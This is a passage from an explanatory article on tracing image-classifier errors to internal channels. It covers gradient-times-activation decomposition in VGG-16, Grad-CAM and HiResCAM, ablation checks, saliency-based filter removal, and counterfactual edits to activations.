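# Tracing a misclassification to the internal channels that respond to the wrong class's attributes

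## What it means to trace a wrong prediction to a channel

An image classifier receives a photograph of a dog and returns the label "cat". Researchers trace the score for "cat" back through the network to an internal channel that responds most strongly to pictures of cats' ears. In this photograph, the channel is active on the dog's ear.

*Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents this case to demonstrate a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Tracing a misclassification means starting from the predicted class, which differs from the true class on the image's label, and working backwards to the internal parts of the network that raised the predicted class's score. Engineers use a trace to try to find where in the network a particular failure arose, whereas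 an error rate measures only how often the classifier fails.

### From pixels to channels

A convolutional network, the kind of classifier discussed here, receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the numbers beneath the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative total with zero. Each filter thus produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Each value in the grid is an activation, though people also use "a channel's activation" to mean the peak or average over the grid. Papers also call a channel a "feature map", a "unit" or sometimes a "neuron".

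Many layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network in which an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions after the first layer, and 256 channels of 6 by 6 after the last convolutional layer.

This shrinking is part of the reason channels respond to different things at different depths. A first-layer filter in that network covers 7 by 7 pixels, which is room for little more than an edge or a patch of colour. A second-layer filter takes the first layer's channels as input, so it can respond to an arrangement of edges, such as a corner. Each later layer combines the channels of the layer before it, and each position in its grid covers a larger part of the photograph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues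 (2020) followed the weights from layer to layer in one classifier and found a circle detector built from curve detectors, and a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

Zeiler and Fergus sorted the channels of their network by eye. They saw corners in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead measured what each channel responded to. They collected images whose pixels were labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, marked the regions where each channel was most active, and computed how much those regions overlapped with each labelled concept. In AlexNet, an early classifier, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

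*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to a version of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part. The number of parts peaked two layers earlier. One channel responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway". Training reinforces any feature that helps the network predict the right label, and detecting airplanes helps it recognize hangars.

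A label like "the airplane channel" is a good guide to when the channel fires, but not to the exact outline of what it fires on. The channel's most active regions overlapped with the actual airplanes by 9%, where 100% would be a perfect match, and the researchers listed any match of 4% or more. On a different dataset, a simple threshold on the channel's peak activation separated airplane photographs from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

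### From channels to a class, and what a contribution is

A classifier has to turn its last channels into one number per class. In the simplest design it averages each channel over all positions, multiplies the average by a weight specific to that channel and that class, and adds up the results:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{kc}\,\bar{F}_k$$

Here $\bar{F}_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$, and $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the network's raw score for it. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

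$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose that "cat" has a logit of 6, "dog" has 4, and every other class is negligible. The probability of "cat" is 88%. If the logit of "dog" falls to 3, the probability of "cat" rises to 95%, although the logit of "cat" hasn't changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making images that excite chosen parts of a network, notes that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. Cheng and colleagues start their trace from the logit, before the softmax combines it with the logits of the other classes.

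Each term $w_{kc}\bar{F}_k$ in the sum is one channel's contribution to the score for one image. A channel with an average activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 for "cat" contributes 2 to the logit of "cat". Splitting the score into these contributions is called a decomposition.

Contributions can be negative, which matters a good deal when tracing errors. Koop's lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduce a figure listing six channels of a classifier and their contributions to "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". One channel adds only 0.30 to "tiger cat" but subtracts 1.24 from "Labrador retriever". Among the three channels that most favour the cat over the dog, it ranks last by what it adds to the cat's score but second by the difference between its two contributions. If such a network mistook a Labrador for a tiger cat, a trace of the cat's score alone would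 rank this channel low.

The simple sum does not hold in VGG-16, where Cheng and colleagues found their cat-ear channel. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, lie between the last channels and the logits, so no single weight links a channel to a class. The researchers instead use the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes as an activation rises. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at every position gives a contribution map (they call it an activation map), and the average over the map is the channel's contribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the article from which Koop took the figure, uses the same product and describes it as a linear approximation. It would be exact if the gradient stayed constant as the activation fell to zero, but in a deep network it usually doesn't. The same product can also split a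 channel's own activation into contributions from the previous layer, which allows a trace to go from the label "cat" back to a channel that responds to ears.

### Ablation, occlusion and maximally activating patterns

Calculating contributions doesn't alter the network, but ablation does. The researcher replaces a channel's activation with zero, or with its average, and runs the network again to see what changes. In their scene classifier, Bau and colleagues set to zero the 4 of 512 channels that mattered most for "ski resort". These channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. With the top 20 channels at zero, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

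*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single channel tends to have little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on a subset of classes. Both accuracies are measured over many images, so for a single misclassified photograph the relevant measurements are how far the wrong class's logit drops when the channel is removed and whether the predicted class changes.

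Occlusion covers part of the image without changing the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network still predicted "pomeranian", but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, it predicted "tennis ball". The experiment shows which part of the image the prediction depends on, but it cannot single out a channel because covering the face changes the activations of many channels at once.

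Researchers name a channel after its maximally activating patterns, the image patterns it responds to most strongly. They find these by searching a dataset for patches, or by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to strengthen the response. For one channel in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, *Feature Visualization* shows several kinds of balls, so a reader would call it a ball channel. These names lose some information. Anyone would label several of GoogLeNet's channels "floppy ear", but according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths and surroundings.

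### Three questions that are easy to run together

The statement "the network called the dog a cat because of a cat-ear channel" combines three claims, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

For a single image, a decomposition shows which channels raised the wrong class's score, to the accuracy of the approximation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel's contribution as the product of two stages: what the channel responds to in the input, and what effect it then has on the output. ReLU keeps activations from falling below zero, but the effect can have either sign, so a highly active channel may be lowering a score. Zeiler and Fergus found a related difference between activation and effect in a photograph of a car. The strongest channel in their top layer responded to the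 text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

Researchers infer what a channel responds to from other images, by finding the patches in a dataset that excite it most. These patches show the channel's behaviour at the extreme, and the researcher then assumes that it was responding to the same kind of thing in the misclassified photograph. That assumption has to be loosened somewhat when a cat-ear channel is active on a dog's ear, since there is no cat's ear in the picture. The usual reply is that the dog's ear looks like a cat's ear.

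*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* states that pictures of what a channel detects don't show how the network combines what its channels detect or why it reached a decision. It assigns those questions to attribution, the family of techniques that includes decomposition. That seems right for decisions in general, but explaining an error takes more. Suppose the cat-ear channel is active on every dog with pointed ears and adds about the same amount to the "cat" score each time, yet the network labels nearly all of those dogs correctly. The channel did raise the wrong score in the misclassified photograph, but something else sets that photograph apart. Perhaps the muzzle was outside the frame, which left the dog channels with little to respond to. Or the label may be wrong, or the training set may have held few dogs of this breed. To explain the error, a researcher has to compare it with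 cases the network got right, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers disagree about how fully a trace explains a wrong prediction. Cheng and colleagues hold that it explains the error fully by showing the cause, in their example a dog's ear that the network mistook for a cat's. A more cautious view is that the trace identifies a possible cause, which researchers must test by changing the channel before they attribute the error to it. Others object to attributing errors to a single channel, because one channel can respond to several unrelated things and one feature can be spread over many channels.

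## The view that the trace shows the cause

Researchers traced wrong answers to regions of a photograph before they traced them to channels. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Das and colleagues collected photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, that the network VGG-16 had misclassified. For each photograph, they drew one heat map of the regions that supported the true class and another of the regions that supported the predicted class. For a picture of a volcano that VGG-16 had labelled "sandbar", the "sandbar" map highlighted the foreground and the "volcano" map highlighted the volcano. The network labelled another picture "syringes", which the researchers say people would find hard to explain without seeing the map for that class.

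They printed six such cases. In three of them, the true class wasn't among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They thought the errors were partly due to ambiguity in the classes, since a picture can contain both a volcano and something like a sandbar but carries only one label. They concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

A heat map shows only which regions supported a class, though. It can show that the foreground supported "sandbar", but not whether the network responded to the colour of the ground or to the line of the shore. Grad-CAM, the method behind the maps, calculates a weight for every channel in the last convolutional layer. It then adds the weighted channels into a single 14 by 14 map, which doesn't show which channels produced the heat in a region.

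Cheng and colleagues keep the channels separate and repeat the calculation further down the network, aiming to show the evidence behind a decision at every level, even when the decision is wrong. The work first appeared in 2022, and they published it in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* the following year.

### From a score to a contribution for each channel

The calculation, which they call gradient-based activation propagation, works on any single number inside the network. For a misclassification, the researcher starts with the logit of the predicted class. Call this number $s$. A backward pass, the same computation that supplies gradients during training, gives the gradient of $s$ at every position $(x,y)$ of channel $k$:

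$$G_k(x,y) = \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_k(x,y)}$$

In this notation, the contribution map $A_k$ and the channel's contribution $\alpha_k$, the average of the map over its $Z$ positions, are:

$$A_k(x,y) = G_k(x,y)\,F_k(x,y) \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)$$

Suppose a channel has a grid of only 2 by 2 positions, with these activations and gradients:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

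The contribution map and the contribution are then:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \alpha = \frac{0 + 2 - 1 + 0}{4} = 0.25$$

The top-left position had a positive gradient, so activity there would have raised the score, but there was none. The bottom-left position was active and lowered the score. Only the top-right position raised it, by enough to make the channel's overall contribution positive.

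Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare this kind of product with the terms of a simple regression, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe the model in general. To explain a particular value of $y$, a researcher looks at the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, because a large weight on an input of zero contributes nothing to that value.

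The comparison with regression holds up better in a deep network than one might expect, and this is probably the best theoretical argument for the causal view. VGG-16 consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling steps that keep the largest value. For a given photograph, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, and each pooling step passes on one particular value. With these steps fixed, the logit is a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a remainder from the biases, the constants that the later layers add to their sums. Adding up gradient times activation over every position in a channel gives that channel's contribution, and the contributions of all the layer's channels add up to exactly the wrong class's logit, apart from that remainder.

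A channel's contribution only approximates how much the score would drop without that channel. Suppose a max-pooling step receives a 5 from one position and a 4 from its neighbour. It passes on the 5, so that position gets the whole gradient and its neighbour gets none. If a researcher sets the 5 to zero, the step passes on the 4 instead, and its output drops by 1 rather than 5. Researchers can't tell from theory alone how often such substitutions change the ranking of a layer's channels.

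### Following a channel down the network

Knowing that a channel in the last layer raised the wrong score leaves open what made that channel active. The researcher finds the position where the channel's contribution map peaks:

$$(\hat{x},\hat{y}) = \arg\max_{(x,y)} A_k(x,y)$$

The activation at that position becomes the new $s$, and the researcher decomposes it into the channels of an earlier layer in the same way. In the 2-by-2 example, the peak is at the top right, so the next step would explain why the channel had an activation of 2 there. The researcher takes the peak from the contribution map rather than the activations, because a channel can be most active at a position unrelated to the class.

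Cheng and colleagues repeat this down to the lowest layers, which they call hierarchical decomposition. VGG-16 has five stages of convolutional layers, and the grid stays the same size within each stage. The researchers use only the last layer of each stage: conv1_2, conv2_2, conv3_3, conv4_3 and conv5_3, where the first digit is the stage and the second is the layer within it. A step from conv5_3 to conv4_3 therefore skips two layers. The derivation is for neighbouring layers, and the support for longer jumps is empirical.

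Even with five layers, which have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, there are about 550 billion possible routes through one channel per layer. Cheng and colleagues therefore follow only the few channels with the largest contributions at each step. With three per step, the finished tree has 363 entries, 243 of them in the bottom layer. Users can open only the branches that interest them, and their project page has an online demo.

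Dropping all but three channels is defensible because a small number of channels account for most of the support for any one decision, and the many others each contribute little. This concentration is greatest near the top of the network. When the researchers decomposed a class score into conv5_3, far fewer than its 512 channels had a positive contribution, whereas nearly every channel did in the step from conv2_2 to conv1_2. Dropping channels therefore loses the least in the upper layers, where channels also respond to recognizable things like ears.

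Several channels often have nearly the same contribution map. To find these near-duplicates, the researchers mark the strong region of each map and divide the area two regions share by the total area they cover. When this ratio exceeds 0.9, they show only the channel with the larger contribution. Near-duplicates are rare in the low layers and common in the high ones, so a single entry near the top of the tree can represent a group of channels that were active in the same place.

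For a photograph of a person, the researchers traced the class score to channels in conv5_3 that responded to the face and the hand. They traced the face channel to channels for an eye, the nose and the lower jaw, and from there the tree continued down to edges and blobs. Selvaraju and colleagues had tried a more direct method, drawing the heat map for a class at earlier and earlier layers of VGG-16, but the maps located the object progressively worse. Tracing stage by stage requires less of an early layer, since a channel in conv3_3 only has to help explain why an eye channel was active.

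Unlike the output of most attribution methods, a tree keeps the intermediate steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique, also works backwards through the network one layer at a time, but it produces a single map of important pixels. The intermediate steps help explain an error, because a map that highlights an ear doesn't show whether the network took the ear for a dog's, a cat's or a fox's.

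### How the contribution maps add up to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the same gradients and activations but combines them in a different order. It first averages each channel's gradient over all positions and then multiplies the whole channel by that one average:

$$M = \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} G_k(x,y)\right) F_k$$

Selvaraju and colleagues then set the negative values of $M$ to zero, so that only regions in favour of the class remain. Before that last operation, Cheng and colleagues show, $M$ equals the sum of the contribution maps:

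$$M = \sum_k A_k$$

The proof assumes the simplest kind of classifier, in which the logit is a weighted sum of channel averages. Each position of channel $k$ then has the same influence on the logit, so the gradient is $w_{kc}/Z$ everywhere. Averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, so the two formulas agree.

VGG-16 doesn't have this design. Its fully connected layers can give different positions of one channel different influence, and averaging the gradients blurs those differences. In the 2-by-2 example, the average gradient is 0.125, so Grad-CAM would assign the channel this map:

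$$0.125 \times \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.25 \\ 0.125 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left position, which lowered the score by 1, now appears to support the class. Draelos and Carin identified this flaw in Grad-CAM and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient by activation at each position before summing the channels. The result is the sum of the contribution maps. For VGG-16, the maps of Cheng and colleagues therefore add up to HiResCAM. They add up to Grad-CAM only in networks of the simpler design.

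The mismatch supports the causal view. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, the Grad-CAM map suggested that a network had predicted "potted plant" from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. Someone looking for the source of an error would want the second map. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the class score if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't cover it, and support for that network has to come from experiments.

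### Checks on VGG-16

The most important experiment compares the calculated contributions with the results of ablation. Cheng and colleagues ablated the channels in the layer below a decision one at a time, by setting each to its average, and treated the resulting drop in the decision's score as the channel's true contribution. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these drops and the calculated contributions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

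They also tried three cheaper ways to score a channel: the peak of the contribution map, the average gradient and the peak gradient. For ImageNet, the correlations were:

| Step | Average of contribution map | Peak of contribution map | Average gradient | Peak gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score to conv5_3 | 0.985 | 0.897 | 0.623 | 0.454 |
| conv5_3 to conv4_3 | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.421 | 0.456 |
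| conv4_3 to conv3_3 | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| conv3_3 to conv2_2 | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.545 | 0.594 |
| conv2_2 to conv1_2 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.472 | 0.606 |

The averaged map does best at every step, by a large margin over the gradients alone. It does about as well on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of photographs, from 0.987 at the top to 0.893 at the bottom. These figures are high for a method that never removes anything. They greatly reduce the worry about pooling, because the substitutions described above must either be uncommon or leave the pattern across channels largely intact.

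Each figure covers one step of the trace. The 0.895 in the last row describes how well the method finds the conv1_2 channels that support a decision in conv2_2, not those that support the class score. A researcher who follows a wrong label through two steps to a channel in conv4_3 has good evidence for each step, but neither correlation measures how far the wrong class's logit would drop if that channel were removed. The second step explains only one activation of one conv5_3 channel, and the logit depends on many others.

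A Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the true drop. The check therefore supports the claim that a channel mattered more than its neighbours, but gives weaker support to any exact percentage. A few channels contribute much more than the rest and largely determine the correlation, so a method could score well even if it got the order of the small channels quite wrong. This matters little for a trace that follows only the largest channels.

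The practical argument for using the gradient is speed. On one graphics card, finding the contributions took about 50 milliseconds per image with the gradient and about 10 seconds with ablation. A full tree with three channels per step needs 121 decompositions. At those speeds, the tree would take about 6 seconds with the gradient and 20 minutes with ablation, so only the gradient is fast enough for interactive use.

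Cheng and colleagues separately tested whether the top channels are enough to reproduce the network's answers. They built a surrogate, a reduced stand-in for the network that relies on the top 16 channels, and its predictions nearly always matched the full model's. This supports ignoring the tail, and the agreement probably extends to errors. Selvaraju and colleagues give VGG-16's error rate on ImageNet as 30.64%. If a surrogate disagreed with such a network on 1% of all images, and every disagreement fell on one of the network's mistakes, it would still disagree on only about 3% of those mistakes. The test is weaker evidence for a trace that ends in one channel, because 16 channels can be enough together even if no single one is. It also doesn't show whether the discarded channels could have produced the same answer.

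Two further checks address a more basic concern, that the maps merely outline whatever is conspicuous in the photograph. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. In the second, the researcher compares the maps with those from a network trained on randomly assigned labels. A method that produces much the same map for a random network as for a trained one can't be explaining what the trained one learned. The contribution maps changed a great deal in both tests, as they should.

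Some pictures in the finished tree have not passed such a test. The researchers use Guided Backpropagation to show which part of the photograph activated a channel. This technique carries gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones at each ReLU. The resulting images are sharp, but according to Draelos and Carin, earlier research had found that the technique produces convincing images even for networks with random weights or random training labels. The images are useful for pointing to a place in the photograph, but the evidence for the trace is in the contributions.

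### The dog with a cat's ear

When VGG-16 misclassified the dog as a cat, it gave "cat" a probability of 99%. Cheng and colleagues decomposed the cat score into the channels of conv5_3, where channel 328 contributed 32.3%. They then decomposed channel 328 into the channels of conv4_3 and found channel 330, which was active on the dog's ear and whose top patches show cats' ears.

Finally they covered the ear in the photograph and ran the network again. It now answered "dog", with a probability of 65%.

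That is a large change from covering one ear. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the logit for "cat" was at least 4.6 above the logit for "dog" when the network gave "cat" 99%, and at least 0.6 below it when the network gave "dog" 65%. Covering the ear therefore shifted the difference between the logits by at least 5.2. A much smaller shift would have changed the answer if the two logits had been close to begin with.

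The case is persuasive mainly because the evidence comes from three different methods. The trace used gradients computed on this photograph. The patches came from other images and were found without gradients. The occlusion test changed the photograph's pixels and used neither gradients nor patches. If the trace had led to a channel that didn't matter, the channel's map might have peaked on the grass or the dog's back, and its patches might have shown wheels. Instead, the map peaked on the dog's ear, the patches showed cats' ears, and covering the ear changed the label. The simplest explanation for these results is the researchers' own, that the network responded to the dog's ear as if it were a cat's.

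Grad-CAM would presumably have highlighted the ear as well, and an engineer might have guessed from the heat map that the ear's shape was at fault. Identifying the channel makes that guess specific enough to test, which the heat map can't do. If channel 330 responds to cats' ears, then other dogs with similar ears should excite it too, and an engineer can check whether they do.

The main text doesn't report how ablating either channel changes the network's output for this photograph, a gap the researchers could have closed with very little work. Setting channel 328 to its average and running the network again would show how much the cat score falls, and doing the same for channel 330 would test both steps of the trace together. The high correlations make it likely that channel 328 would matter, but they measure the method's general accuracy, not its accuracy on this image. Occlusion can't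 replace these tests because it doesn't isolate a single channel.

The main text also doesn't decompose the dog score. Perhaps the dog channels responded normally and the cat's ear outweighed them, as the researchers seem to suggest, or perhaps the dog logit was unusually low. Running the same decomposition from the dog logit would take about 50 milliseconds and would help distinguish these possibilities.

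Channel 328 is a major contributor, with 32.3% of the support for "cat", a striking concentration in a layer of 512 channels. But about two-thirds of the support comes from other channels, some of which may have responded to the same ear and some to the muzzle or the fur. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing channels one at a time is a limited test when several of them share a feature. The name "cat's ear" for channel 330 is also only as reliable as the channel's top patches.

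None of this counts against the researchers' explanation, but it means the published evidence for the role of the image region is stronger than that for the two channels. When the researchers changed the ear, the label changed. Their evidence for the channels is the gradients, backed by a method that usually agrees with ablation.

### A picket fence and a church

Their second case involves an adversarial example, an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify it. The network correctly labels the original photograph, which shows a picket fence, but labels the altered copy "church".

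Unlike the dog example, this gives a researcher a nearly identical photograph that the network classified correctly. The weights are the same in both runs, and the scene looks the same to a person, so the new label must come from a difference in activations. A researcher can read those activations directly at every layer, without approximation. Cheng and colleagues compare the peak activations of channels before and after the alteration. They also report an average over the validation set, which is made up of images held back from training, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single well-chosen image.

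This extension is useful for the causal view because nobody looking at the altered fence would guess "church". If a trace can find the channels whose activity changed with the label, it explains an error that looking at the image can't. A dog's ear, by contrast, does resemble a cat's, so a sceptic could say that the trace of that error only confirmed what anyone would have guessed from the picture.

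However, the comparison favors gradient-based methods. Someone who makes an adversarial example typically uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change, so a method that also relies on gradients is more likely to find the channels through which the change took effect than it would be with an accidental error. Peak activation is also a cruder measure than contribution. In the 2-by-2 example, raising the activation at the bottom left from 1 to 3 would raise the channel's peak from 2 to 3 but, at the same gradients, lower its contribution from 0.25 to −0.25. A channel that becomes more active in the altered copy may therefore count for or against the new label, depending on the sign of its gradient.

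## The view that a channel must be changed before it is blamed

When Cheng and colleagues covered the dog's ear, VGG-16's prediction changed, but they did not change channels 328 and 330. More cautious researchers treat such a trace as a list of possible causes. Before blaming a channel for an error, they change the channel or its weights, run the network again on the same photograph, and check whether it now predicts the true class.

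Changing a single channel to test its role takes one extra run. The hard parts are deciding what to change and by how much, and knowing what a corrected answer proves.

### Filters to which an error is unusually sensitive

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, look for suspects among the network's weights instead of its activations. They start from the loss, the number that training reduces. For a classifier this is usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

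$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss depends on the true class $y$, which a trace of the wrong class's logit ignores. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight $\theta_i$. The researchers drop the sign and average over the $n_k$ weights of filter $k$ to get the filter's saliency:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

A high saliency means that small changes to the filter would greatly change the loss. The researchers use images held back from training because training has already brought the gradients on the training images close to zero.

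Raw saliency is a poor guide to a particular error, since early filters tend to score higher than deep ones whatever the image. Levin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early filters respond to edges and textures, which nearly every photograph contains. Early layers also have fewer filters, so each one matters more, and its effects build up through all the layers that follow. To find filters that are unusually salient for one image, the researchers subtract each filter's mean saliency over the held-out set, $\mu_k$, and divide by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$:

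$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an early filter has a mean saliency of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and scores 0.35 on a misclassified photograph. A late filter has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and scores 0.06. The early filter has the higher raw saliency, but its standardised score is only 0.5, while the late filter's is 4. A high standardised score means that the saliency is unusual for that filter, but the filter may still matter little to the answer.

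Misclassified images had higher standardised saliency on average than correctly classified ones, especially in the deeper layers. Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gradient of this loss at a class's logit is the class's predicted probability, minus one for the true class. Suppose a network gives "cat" 88% and "dog" 12%. If the photograph shows a dog, the gradients at the cat and dog logits are 0.88 and −0.88. If it shows a cat, they are −0.12 and 0.12. Every weight's gradient is computed from these logit gradients, so with the same activations the misclassified photograph would have about seven times the raw saliency in every filter, even if no filter was at fault.

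The same arithmetic partly explains another result. The researchers compared saliency profiles, which list the scores for all filters, and found that a misclassified image's nearest neighbours mostly involve the same two classes, in either order. For example, the neighbours of a great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz, another large white dog, include kuvaszes mistaken for great Pyrenees. Swapping the two classes flips the sign of the gradients at their logits, and taking the absolute value then removes the sign. Still, the profiles seem to capture more than the pair of labels. In one group of beagles and basset hounds that the network had confused, the photographs were taken from above or left out the legs, and leg length is a main difference between the breeds.

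### What happens when the salient filters are removed

To test the ranking, Levin and colleagues ablated the most salient filters of ResNet-50, a classifier with 49 convolutional layers. They set each filter's weights and the biases of the rescaling step that follows it to zero, so that its channel was zero everywhere. They did this for every image in ImageNet's validation set that the network had misclassified, and compared the results with those from ablating random filters or the least salient ones.

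Removing about 30 filters, little more than 0.1% of the total, worked best and corrected 12% of the errors. Removing more filters corrected fewer errors. Removing 100 filters lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing the least salient filters had no effect on that confidence.

The ranking is much better than chance at finding filters that support the wrong answer, but hardly any of the lost confidence went to the true class. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the same work, plots the average change in true-class confidence on a scale that runs only from −2% to +1.5%. The average gain peaked at around 20 filters and later became a loss. If these are percentage points, and if the uncorrected images kept their true-class confidence, then the corrected 12% gained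 an average of only about 12 points. Many of them were probably close to being classified correctly to begin with. Changing random filters also corrected some images, though more slowly, and changing even the least salient filters corrected a number that the researchers call nontrivial.

At least 88% of the errors remained at every number of filters tried. Choosing the number separately for each photograph would do somewhat better, but most errors would probably remain. Some filters may still have been responsible for those errors, because deletion is a crude change and the absolute value in the saliency formula doesn't show whether a filter should be strengthened or weakened. A filter can be salient because strengthening it would help the true class, and deleting such a filter makes matters worse. When the researchers instead adjusted the 150 most salient filters by one small step in the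 direction that lowers the loss, they corrected as many images as they did by adjusting the whole network.

Deleting a filter may not fix other errors. If the photograph lacks evidence for "dog", removing whatever supports "cat" may only change the prediction to "fox". If the label itself is wrong, ablation should not be expected to make the model predict it.

Two smaller experiments suggest that a salient filter is not necessarily at fault for an error. Ablating salient filters also lowered the network's confidence on images it had classified correctly, and adding a little random noise to the salient filters of misclassified images had much the same effect as deleting them. Both results are what one would expect if saliency identifies the filters on which the current answer depends, whether that answer is right or wrong. Saliency does measure sensitivity well. When the researchers searched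 directly for the small change to the weights that most altered the loss, the top 100 filters from that search and the top 100 by saliency had 95 in common, on average.

### The smallest change that restores the true class

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, keep the direction of the change. They work only with the last activations before the decision layer, the layer that turns activations into logits. In the ResNet classifiers they study, each of these activations is one channel's average over the image. The researchers leave the photograph and the weights alone and look for a vector $\omega$ to add to the activations so that the network names the true class. They find it by minimising:

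$$L_{\text{mis}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(h_t(h_b(x) + \omega),\, y\big) + \lambda_1|\omega|_1 + \lambda_2|\omega|_2$$

Here $h_b(x)$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$, $h_t$ is the decision layer, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss described above. The two penalties, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, keep the change small. The first pushes most entries of $\omega$ to zero, so only a few channels stand out.

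A negative entry marks an activation that was too high and that the search had to lower, while a positive entry marks one that was too low. Suppose the logit of "cat" is 6 and the logit of "dog" is 4. Channel A has a weight of 0.8 for "cat" only, and channel B has a weight of 0.8 for "dog" only. Lowering A by 1.25 and raising B by 1.25 makes the two logits equal. Finding both channels is an improvement on tracing the cat score, which would find A and miss B.

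The labels "excessive" and "insufficient" need some care, however, because a channel can count as excessive when it was barely active. In a linear decision layer, the effect of changing a channel by one unit depends on its weights, not on how active it is, so the search tends to select channels whose weights differ most between the true class and its rivals. If channel A had an activation of only 0.5 in this photograph, lowering it by 1.25 would leave it at −0.75. ReLU makes negative activations impossible, but the loss as written does not prevent the search from producing them.

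The more recent *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) edits one component of an image representation at a time, moving it no further than a minimum or maximum taken from the dataset. It also edits pairs, lowering one component while raising another. Each edited value stays within the range that real images produce, though no real image might have that combination of values. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) looks for similar decreases and increases across regions of the image. It generates a version of the input that the network classifies correctly and compares the feature maps before and after. Regions that lose activity point to the wrong class, and regions that gain it point to the true one.

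### Editing the decision layer

Ju and colleagues use their search to decide which channels to show an engineer. They run it on all the errors in one class, record the five leading channels for each image, and synthesise pictures for the channels that come up most often. The engineer then picks those that respond to something irrelevant to the class. The researchers tried to automate this choice with a score for how closely a channel's feature resembles the class. The score matched people's choices when the feature and the class were largely unrelated, but it failed for water and waterbirds, which naturally go together.

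Deleting the chosen channels would harm other classes that use them. Instead, the researchers retrain the decision layer with an extra penalty. Let $p_c$ be the probability of class $c$ and $p_c'$ its probability with the suspect channel at zero:

$$L_{\text{edit}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_3\left|\frac{p_c}{p_c'} - o\right|_2$$

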